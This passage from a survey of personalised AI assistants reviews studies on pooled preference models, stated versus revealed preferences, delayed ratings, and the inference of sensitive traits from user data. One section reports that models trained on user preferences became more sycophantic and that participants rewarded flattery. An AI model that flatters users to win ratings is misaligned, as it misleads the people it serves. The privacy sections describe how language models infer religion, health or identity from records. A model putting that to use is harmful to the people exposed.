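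A large pool can also be too uniform. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that people's weights must together cover every combination of base functions that could change which response is best for somebody. If everyone in the pool gives warmth a weight of zero, their choices contain no information about warmth, however large the pool is. With six base functions that all matter, the pool needs at least six people whose weights are not combinations of one another's.

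Kang measures the total reward that people lose when the system doesn't give them their best response. With enough diversity, this total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs; otherwise it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of requests. In a simulation with ten users and ten base functions, nearly all the mistakes came early in a run of 400,000 requests.

The claim that diversity is necessary may be too strong. Kang also assumes that each person's best response always beats the next best by a fixed margin, and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. These assumptions may rule out every case in which diversity fails, because under them two models that predict almost the same rewards must recommend the same responses. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset relies on these assumptions and is stated without reference to diversity.

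### Tastes that the shared model lacks

Kang's theorems cover people already in the pool. A newcomer may care about something nobody in the pool cared about. Suppose Ruth likes an assistant to ask her a question before giving advice, and no base function measures this. If two responses differ only in this respect, the model gives them equal rewards and predicts that she will choose each half the time, however consistently she picks the one with the question.

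The result is worse if responses that begin with a question also tend to be short. The model will then attribute Ruth's choices to a liking for conciseness, and she will get curt advice. Answering more questions wouldn't correct this, because PReF chooses them to refine its estimates of the existing weights. If the model still predicted her choices poorly after she had answered many questions, that would be a warning sign. P-GenRM has an advantage here because it can write a new criterion in words.

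There is little direct evidence about who gets poor results. Zhang and colleagues report P-GenRM's accuracy for each of their 50 groups of PRISM users, which ranges from 58% to 75%. Small groups did about as well as large ones. But the differences between groups could be due to chance. The typical group had only about 105 comparisons, so chance alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the actual figure was four. The groups were also based on the model's own descriptions of people, so someone whose tastes it misunderstood would be in the wrong group.

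People can also be missing from the data. PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, and Bose and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than six conversations. So the people with the shortest records, who depend most on pooling, had no influence on LoRe's results.

### Testing the models on the same people

Most of this research measures how well a model predicts recorded choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to judge models trained on their own preferences. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had taken part in the original PRISM study about two years earlier.

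Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The *generic* model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available language model from Meta.
- The *pooled* model was the same model after further training on all the PRISM participants' preferences together.
- The *individual* model had similar training but also learned ten artificial tokens for each person, which the system placed before that person's messages. It built these tokens from components that everyone shared, much as PReF builds reward functions.
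- The *prompted* model received a written description of the person, either basic demographic facts or a summary of their preferences, and was either the 8B model or a larger version.

Participants had conversations about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each conversation, they sent one opening message to all four models and chose their favourite reply. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and saying how much they would pay for each.

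| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly payment compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's preferences clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's preferences. The individual model's ratings were only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, though this difference was statistically significant. The difference in first choices was borderline, and the two models' chances of ranking first after a full conversation did not differ significantly.

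The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence about today's leading assistants, which are far more capable than the models Kirk and colleagues used. Its first replies were also the shortest, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained on preferences. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed most of the prompted model's disadvantage, but the individual model still had a clear advantage over the generic one.

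Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, a shortcut similar to that in most of PReF's tests. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the individual and pooled models in the opposite order from the participants. When it held its own conversations, it ranked all four models in the same order as the participants did, but picked the person's favourite only 32% of the time. Simulated users were therefore a reasonable guide to which models people preferred overall, but a poor guide to what a particular person preferred.

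### What people rewarded

The two models trained on preferences were also more *sycophantic*, meaning that they flattered people and agreed with them too readily. On a scale from 1 to 10, another language model rated them 0.50 points higher than the other two models for sycophancy, 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific answers.

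Participants rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, a reply's rating rose by 4.88 points for each extra point of specificity and by 2.25 for each extra point of sycophancy. If these relationships are causal, half a point of sycophancy raised a rating by about 1.1 points, not much less than the 1.46 points gained from individual training. On reflection, people might endorse their liking for specific answers but are less likely to endorse a liking for flattery, and a rating given after a few minutes doesn't show which of the two it reflects.

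People's behaviour was a much weaker guide to their favourite model than their explicit judgements were. Ratings and offers to pay agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Signals such as which model a person replied to first, or how much they wrote to it, agreed with explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance with four models. Someone may write a lot to a model because it is interesting or because they have to keep clarifying what they meant.

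Participants also rated six methods of personalisation from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and respect for their autonomy. Active methods, based on deliberate judgements, averaged 74.2, and passive methods averaged 52.5. Participants were most accepting of stated preferences and ratings of answers, and least accepting of psychological characteristics and physiological responses, such as the pulse and brain data described earlier. Chat history fell in between, because participants found it useful but thought it gave them less control. The average for passive methods suggests mixed feelings, and people may accept more in practice than they say they would in a survey.

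### Thin data or similar tastes?

The individual model may have gained so little because it had so little data. PRISM participants averaged about five conversations and 46 ratings each, and ratings from the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. As with Ruth's six ratings, a sensible system would stay close to the average even if people differed a good deal. If so, longer records would widen the gap between the individual and pooled models.

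Alternatively, people may want much the same things from a chatbot, in which case t is small and longer records would make little difference. Participants generally preferred longer and more specific answers, and the pooled model achieved three quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings without any information about the user.

The shrinkage example suggests a way to test these explanations. When t is 0.5, using a person's own ratings as well as everyone's average reduces the squared error by 0.07 with six ratings and 0.19 with 50. When t is 0.1, the reduction is close to zero in both cases. Researchers could train individual models on five, 20 and 50 conversations from the same people and see whether the gap grows as the number of conversations increases.

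As another explanation, Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personal. People with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so the model can learn which kind of answer suits each kind of question. If participants returned to their old subjects, the model could adapt to their tastes without data identifying them. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of their preferences still applied.

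Limited data and similar tastes probably both contribute, but PRISM-X can't show how much each does. Its result also applies to chatbot answers, where most people prefer the same broad qualities. Ruth and Daniel, by contrast, want opposite things when the phone rings at 11 p.m. When people disagree that strongly, t is large, and an assistant should move away from the average after far fewer examples.

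## Asking people compared with watching them

Asking Ruth whether she wants late calls may be the quickest way to find out. One answer could replace weeks of phone logs, provided she can put what she wants into words and her answer is still true when the phone rings. Several research teams have compared what people say they want with what their choices imply.

### Thirteen choices or a few sentences

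*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared asking people with watching them choose between gambles. The researchers had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum or a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries, with their own choices on the screen for reference. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices and another received the instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers counted how many of these each agent had predicted. A randomly drawn decision, made by the person or by an agent, determined a cash bonus, so everyone had a reason to take the tasks seriously.

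| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| Instructions written by the person | 71% |
| Instructions written by Claude from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the person's instructions. Easy questions helped less, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

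This result suggests that people convey their preferences better by demonstrating them than by describing them. It doesn't quite establish that watching people works better than asking them, because participants knew that an agent would learn from their 13 choices, and those choices closely resembled the ones it had to predict. Ruth didn't create her phone log knowing that an agent would learn from it, and the behaviour it records doesn't closely resemble the choices an agent would have to predict.

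Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, while 27% did equally well with either. Much of this variation could be luck, though Ellis and Huang treat it as a difference between people. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so a single question could decide which agent did better. If choices had the same small advantage for everyone, chance alone would make choices work better for about 48% of people and instructions for about 30%.

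Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out better, which isn't reliably above half. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often fail to recognise which method suits them. But if the differences in how well the agents did were mostly luck, participants had little basis for telling which one suited them.

### Whether predicting choices is a fair test

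The scoring treats each person's later choices as the truth, including any mistakes. Six of the 13 questions in each round were there to reveal a well-known inconsistency. The table shows two pairs of these questions, with probabilities from the experiment and invented prizes.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| Second pair | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

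Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, anyone who prefers the safer option in one pair should prefer it in the other.

Suppose Ruth instructs the agent to take the option with the higher average payout. That is the riskier option in both pairs ($32 against $30, and $8 against $7.50). If she then takes the certain $30 herself, the agent that followed her instructions loses a point, whether she forgot to mention that she likes certainty or broke a rule she would still stand by.

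About half of the advantage of learning from choices came from these six questions. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no such inconsistencies in the first round, and each inconsistency widened the gap by 1.5 points. Learning from choices therefore helped most with the people whose choices are hardest to defend as preferences. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because choices predicted 99% of answers and instructions 95% even on the easy questions, where one option was plainly better. Some instructions must therefore have been incomplete or unclear.

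Ellis and Huang blame people's difficulty in writing down what they want, and cite the success of Claude's instructions, which were about six times as long as people's own. That success shows that prose can carry most of the information in people's choices, but not that people misdescribed their preferences. Claude wrote its instructions from the choices, so they would have included any bias in those choices.

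The planner theorem implies that treating the later choices as the truth is an assumption about how people decide. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience, for example, leads them to say one thing and do another. A fairer test would show people the questions on which their instructions and choices conflicted, and ask them a few days later which of the two they would change.

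### What people say they value in an answer

Chatbot answers differ from one another in more ways than lotteries do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people from PRISM, the 2023 dataset that several teams have used to test pooled models. Before talking to any chatbot, they rated the importance of seven qualities of an AI's answers, including creativity, factuality and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a 100-point scale.

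The researchers measured each quality in several ways, including a feature computed from the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity or the density of numbers and names for factuality, and how strongly other participants perceived the quality in the model that produced the answer. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them did not reward the matching text feature more. They did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on that quality, by 0.85 points for each standard deviation of both measures. The text features may have shown no effect partly because most of them were only weakly related to the qualities they stood for.

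Length mattered much more, although the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features held constant. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict their taste for length, but their written comments did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The software that searched the comments missed about four in five such requests, so the exact strength of this relationship is uncertain.

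Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to how others perceived each model | +0.02 |
| Add the person's past ratings, as tastes for text features | −0.02 |
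| Add the person's past ratings, as tastes for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past written comments | +0.13 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add nothing personal, but use a more flexible model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in 770. Of the gains from personal data, only the one from comments was clearly above zero, and with 12 comparisons even that could be luck. Past ratings, the closest thing here to watching people, did no better.

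People did have lasting differences in taste. The weight they gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Those people were hard to identify, because the typical person had only six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to weights estimated from the other half. This suggests that, at least for length, having so little data per person helps explain the small gain from individual training in PRISM-X.

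It also suggests an easy remedy, because anyone who likes short answers can say so in one sentence. Chen and colleagues recommend fitting the question to the decision. A system that has to choose how long an answer should be should ask about length, since a rating of how much someone values helpfulness doesn't show what length they prefer.

### Second thoughts after using the advice

A rating given straight after an answer comes before the person has tried the recipe or booked the hotel. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect ratings again later. When somebody discusses one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, with a chatbot, BITE prompts them to rate the answer. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail for one, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and uses many of the same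 words. If it finds one, it displays the original conversation and prompts them for new ratings.

BITE also requests consent in stages. It keeps a list of visited sites, page titles and times on the person's own computer. At the second rating, it shows the period between the conversation and the email and requests the browsing history from that period, limited to relevant sites. The person decides each time whether to share it. Someone unwilling to share their whole browsing history might share the two days they spent planning a holiday, and by then they know what those two days contain. Three of the eight people who tried BITE wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

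Those eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. One rating rose after a participant read several papers on a project and decided that the chatbot's answer had been more accurate than it first seemed.

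The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for testing five kinds of rating. The 71 follow-ups also provide limited evidence because a few people probably supplied most of the changes. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which is what the test gives when four people all change in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably compared one average per person. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations. People gave second ratings only when an email prompted them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of using the advice from the effects of time passing or being asked to reconsider. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed judgements, but it provides almost no evidence about how people's judgements usually change.

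Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either the earlier or the later rating as correct, and they point out that hindsight can distort the later one. For example, a sensible restaurant recommendation may get a low rating because the chef was ill that night.

### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

An assistant can ask people for personal information all at once or pick it up as they talk. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's answers to a long survey about their life, personality and habits. Another group's had a summary of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's had no personal information.

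The survey and memory groups rated their chatbots as far more tailored to them than the third group did, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate, and they felt no closer to them. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups.

After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone too soon. That explanation doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories on the first day. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions for personalising answers, which the researchers acknowledge may account for the difference. Willingness to follow advice later rose faster in the survey group than in the group without personalisation.

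By the end, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group with no personalisation was. In the memory group, the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster from day to day, although people didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. The memory group's result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

Both personalised chatbots used only what people had told them and were instructed not to guess anything further. The trial therefore compared two kinds of stated information and didn't test inferred preferences. Users felt known but rated the help no higher, which suggests that feeling known is not a reliable measure of how helpful people find personalisation.

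### Working out values from other values

Researchers have tested whether a model can infer a person's other values from the ones they have stated. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) uses the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The researchers turned each person's answers into plain statements, gave a model up to 200 of them, and asked it to pick the statement that the same person would agree with on a different question.

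GPT-4o predicted answers correctly 63.5% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picked the most common answer (65.0%). A small model trained for the task reached 74.7%. But a simple method that relied on people with similar answers reached 73.7%, so combining answers across people was enough to get most of the improvement. Demographic facts added little.

More recent systems first turn the answers into a profile. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 14 separately instructed copies of a language model, one for each area of the survey, to summarise the answers of 480 people from 12 countries. A model given the full profile reproduced 90.8% of a person's answers, but the profile had been written from those same answers, so this mostly tested recall. When the researchers hid a whole area, such as economic values, the model had to infer the missing answers. Its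 accuracy on the hidden area averaged 57.4%, which was 5.3 points higher than when it was given a list of the person's other statements instead of a profile.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information a profile loses. One model reads a person's past ratings, for example of offensive posts or moral dilemmas, and writes a profile of the values behind them. A second model uses the profile to predict new ratings, and its error is larger when it gave a lower probability to the person's actual rating. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the past ratings themselves and 0.86 with the profile. The profile then keeps 0.14 of a possible 0.20, or 70%. In the four largest datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information. They also predicted ratings better than demographic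 facts did, except for political opinions, where a person's political affiliation was highly informative.

The loss of up to 30% may be worth accepting because a person can read a profile and object to it, which is hardly possible with hundreds of raw ratings. But these tests all predict one set of answers from another, so they can't show whether the inferred values match what people do or what they would endorse on reflection.

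### Which source should prevail

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on what people say or what they do, partly because they have different conflicts between the two in mind. Ellis and Huang favour using choices to direct an AI agent, but caution that the benefit varies from person to person. Chen and colleagues think the answer depends on what the system has to decide. Beshears and colleagues would use both sources and take neither at face value. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) hold that the person should have the final say over how a system represents them.

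Existing models differ in how they weigh a person's choices against their instructions. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang link this difference to how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, though they didn't test that explanation. Switching assistants may therefore change how much weight a person's instructions get.

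No single ranking suits every conflict. These are cases that Ruth's assistant might face.

| Conflict | What should prevail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She has banned late calls but usually answers them | The ban, until she changes it | It limits what the assistant may do, while the log shows only what she does once the phone has rung |
| She asks for "concise" answers but keeps choosing longer ones | Her choices | People describe such tastes poorly, and a mistake costs little |
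| She wants somewhere lively tonight but usually books quiet restaurants | Tonight's request | She has a reason that isn't in her record |
| She says she never sleeps before one, but her watch shows midnight | The watch, for the time only | It measures sleep better than memory does, but can't show what she wants done about it |
| She banned late calls in March, and her father has since fallen ill | Neither | The assistant should ask whether the ban still applies |

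Assistants with long memories are at particular risk of misapplying a remembered preference, for example when recommending a restaurant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests for this by having a model decide whether to ignore the preference, use part of it, or let it determine the answer.

The case for overriding a stated limit is strongest in an emergency, when waiting for an answer could do serious harm. Otherwise, a conflict between the ban and the log is a good reason to ask Ruth about it rather than to start putting calls through.

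### Guessing first and then asking

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to save more trouble than the question causes. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that Ruth would want her brother's late calls put through, and each wrong decision causes her 6 units of trouble. Acting on the guess causes an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units per call. If her answer when asked directly would be right 90% of the time, acting on it causes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 units, so asking saves 1.2 units per call. At breakfast, the distraction might cause her perhaps 1 unit of trouble, which the next call would make up for. At 11 p.m. it might cause 5 units, which would take five calls to make up for. If the assistant were already 95% sure, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong shouldn't change its decision, so there would be no point in asking.

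People also seem to like being asked. In a user study for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants tended to prefer responses that left them in control, for example by checking with them before acting.

Sapkota and colleagues, who include the lead researcher on GUM, apply the same idea to people's long-term goals. Their system, Tempo, drafts a list of goals from a person's computer use and lets the person correct it. It begins with twelve questions about the person's roles, routines, worries and priorities, but doesn't ask for their goals. It then takes screenshots and builds up its account in four levels:

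1. *Operations* are single events, such as a search or a message.
2. *Actions* are groups of operations with one immediate purpose, such as comparing schools in another city.
3. *Activities* are recurring patterns of actions, such as planning a move.
4. *Strivings* are the lasting aims that activities serve, such as making a stable home for a growing family.

Behaviour is most ambiguous at the last step. The same searches would also fit someone who wants to leave a town where they no longer feel at home. Tempo therefore shows each striving with the activities, actions and screenshots behind it. The user can reword or delete the striving, merge it with another, or move an activity elsewhere. The software blocks any later update that would alter an entry the user has edited.

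Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week. They rated 80% of its strivings positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for two simpler versions that didn't use the twelve answers. The answers made more difference to whether a striving reflected people's priorities rather than just what they happened to do. On that question, people rated 87% of strivings positively with the answers and 73% without them. The answers also led Tempo to make some confident mistakes, such as telling a participant that they were moving into software engineering when they had no such plan.

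Participants found it much easier to follow Tempo's reasoning when they could trace a striving through its levels than when they saw only screenshots. The layout may not explain the whole difference, because the two displays contained different strivings. Each person edited their list only once, at the end of the week, so the trial didn't test whether corrections improve later guesses or whether an assistant with a corrected list gives better help.

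A person's approval of a guess is also weaker evidence than it looks. Several participants accepted flattering strivings without checking the evidence behind them. Sapkota and colleagues compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people accept a vague description as specific to them. Other participants changed what was recorded by acting differently. One worked harder than usual because the system was recording them, and another blocked WhatsApp for the week. Their strivings may describe the people they wanted to be, which might be closer to an endorsed preference than their usual behaviour is, or might only reflect a wish to look good while being observed.

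Some participants could see that a striving was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it. One asked for a few alternatives to choose from, and Sapkota and colleagues recommend adding them. At breakfast, Ruth's assistant could likewise offer her three options: keep her rule, let all family calls through, or let only her brother's calls through while their father is in hospital. She might recognise the last option at once as what she wanted, even if she had never thought to write it down.

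## Sensitive traits disclosed by the same records

If Ruth lets her brother's calls through while their father is in hospital, her assistant learns a useful preference, and also that a close relative is ill. A *sensitive trait* is an attribute, such as health, sexuality, religion or politics, whose disclosure can harm the person. These traits affect what people eat, buy, read and avoid. A model that accurately predicts someone's preferences therefore also contains evidence about any sensitive traits that affect them, whether or not its developers intended that.

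### Why deleting the trait doesn't hide it

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 50 of whom are observant Muslims. Its developers delete the column that records religion but keep the preferences the assistant needs to order lunch and arrange meetings.

| Stored preference | Observant Muslim users | Other users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pork | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| No alcohol | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
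| Friday lunchtimes free | 60% | 10% | 6 |

If none of these preferences is known, the odds that a user is an observant Muslim are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. For a user with all three, the odds are 9.5 × 4.5 × 6 = 256.5 times as high, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. This assumes that the preferences are unrelated within each group. If other people who avoid pork also tend to avoid alcohol, the probability is lower, but still well above the original 5%.

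Each of these preferences is a *proxy*, meaning information from which someone can infer the deleted trait. Deleting the proxies too would hide the trait better, but the assistant needs them to order the right lunch. This conflict arises only for preferences that vary with the trait. If window seats are equally popular in both groups, storing a preference for them reveals nothing about religion.

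### Likes and phone logs

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, showed how much such proxies can disclose. They built a table of the Facebook pages that 58,466 American volunteers had liked, compressed it into 100 underlying patterns by singular value decomposition, and used these patterns to predict traits. Recommender systems compress similar tables to predict what people will like, as PReF does at the start of its training, so the trait detector differed from a preference model only in its last step.

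The model distinguished gay from heterosexual men with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, 0.82 for Christians from Muslims, and 0.60 for predicting whether a person's parents had separated. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The model relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, each of which was only weak evidence.

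Phone logs can disclose personality, which is usually less sensitive than health or religion but can help advertisers and political campaigns to target people. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that used 30 days of phone activity from 624 volunteers. Among broad traits, the model predicted extraversion best, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and questionnaire scores, so the phone data accounted for about 14% of the variation. It couldn't predict agreeableness at all. One unexpected predictor of people's love of order was how full the battery was when they unplugged their phones.

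### How often a positive result is right

An AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the people a detector flags have the trait. That share also depends on how common the trait is. Suppose that 5% of people have a trait, and that a detector flags 90% of those who have it (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*). Among 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
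|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Don't have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged people (32%) have the trait. The detector classifies 900 people correctly overall, whereas a program that labelled everyone as not having the trait would classify 950 correctly.

In Kosinski and colleagues' data, 4.3% of men were labelled gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, an AUC of 0.88 allows a threshold with sensitivity and specificity both about 80%. Only about 15% of the men flagged at that threshold would be gay. A stricter threshold would make each flag more reliable but miss more gay men.

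A flag that is usually wrong can still be dangerous. In the table, a flag raises the probability that a person has the trait from 5% to 32%, which may be enough for an employer or a hostile government to act on.

### Text and chat histories

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people with known traits to train their model. Language models can infer traits without such training because they have already learned many associations from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving GPT-4 the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asking it to infer attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's answers matched the researchers' own labels 85.5% of the time. In one example, it placed a commuter in Melbourne because the person complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. After software blanked out places,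 names and dates, GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

These figures are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The test was also favourable to the model, because the researchers inferred the labels by reading the profiles and left out any they weren't fairly sure of. It therefore mostly covered attributes that people had made fairly clear.

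In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) checked a model's inferences against people's survey answers. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which people directly stated traits such as age, gender or religion. A freely available model, Llama 3.3 70B, then inferred three attributes from the remaining messages. The scores are F1 scores weighted by group size.

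| Attribute | Language model | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The result for country is less surprising given that many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and that some place names probably remained, since the filter that removed messages didn't target them. The result for gender partly reflects the model's tendency to guess "male". It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because it took questions about software or finance as evidence that the user was a man. It also placed many Pakistani and Nigerian users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over.

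For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories were the best source for predicting voting preference, though the score was only 0.52. Google searches were best for income, at 0.62, and YouTube searches for religion, at 0.83. ChatGPT histories scored 0.71 for religion, but that may not reflect any real inference, because about 80% of Indians are Hindu and, if the participants were typical, always guessing "Hindu" would score about 0.71. An assistant that reads several of these sources could combine the evidence from them.

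Personality is harder to infer from chats. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers did better than chance in several cases, and Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 60%. Guessing would give 33% if the three levels were equally common. In Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, a GPT-4 chatbot estimated personality best when instructed to draw out relevant information, with an average correlation of 0.44.

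### Bodies and brains

Wearables can disclose health conditions more directly. Some smartwatches check the pulse for irregular heart rhythms, and some apps use skin temperature to estimate ovulation. An assistant that collects these readings to work out whether Ruth wants a quiet evening also holds evidence about her heart and her fertility. The readings may do little to help it predict what she wants, since neither heart rate nor skin temperature helped predict which scrolling sessions people regretted.

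Brain recordings can disclose things that people haven't chosen to communicate. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues showed images, including bank cards and maps, to volunteers wearing a cheap EEG headset. People's brains respond more strongly to images that mean something to them, and the researchers used these responses to guess private facts such as a person's bank. The recordings reduced the uncertainty about such facts by only about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. The method required control over what the volunteers saw, which an app that works with a headset usually has.

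*Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Leiva, Traver et al., 2024) describes work in which brain responses to images matched the preferences of a person's group, even when the person reported no such preference. The responses could reflect a hidden preference, but people might also respond to an image because they recognise it as something their group likes. The paper also describes a system that used brain responses to generate images that a particular person found attractive. If the images are of faces, learning which ones a person finds attractive is nearly the same task as learning their sexual orientation.

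### What an assistant's messages disclose

An assistant can reveal a sensitive trait just by acting on a preference. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a work trip for someone with diabetes. If it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the coordinator can guess the condition even if the assistant never mentions diabetes.

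Huang and colleagues tested five leading models with invented users whose stored records contained evidence of a health condition, a religion or money troubles. The models didn't need this evidence to answer the users' routine messages about hotels, transport and meals. Another language model read each answer and guessed the user's traits. The researchers counted a leak if its top guess was right for any of five answers to the same message. From the leak rate, they subtracted the rate for answers written without the sensitive records.

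When given ordinary instructions to personalise, GPT-6.1 Sol named the trait in 10.3% of cases, but the other model could infer it in 35.8%. When the researchers removed the trait's name from the stored records and kept the surrounding details, the inference rate fell only to 30.3%. Real leaks may be less frequent, because the researchers counted the worst of five answers, which raises the rate, and a recipient such as a busy hotel clerk is unlikely to examine each message for sensitive traits.

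### From a set of records to a name

Removing a person's name from their records doesn't make the records anonymous. Earlier research showed that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile-phone data, and that a few film ratings could link anonymous Netflix users to public profiles. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues extended this to ordinary text in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed direct identifiers from descriptions of them. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users, misidentified 25, and gave no answer for the rest.

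People who link their own accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues also point out that guesses become less reliable when fewer of the targets can be found. If the agent searched for 1,000 people, only 100 of whom had a public profile, it would find 67 of them at the same success rate. If it also named the wrong person as often as before, it would make 74 false identifications, so fewer than half its answers would be right.

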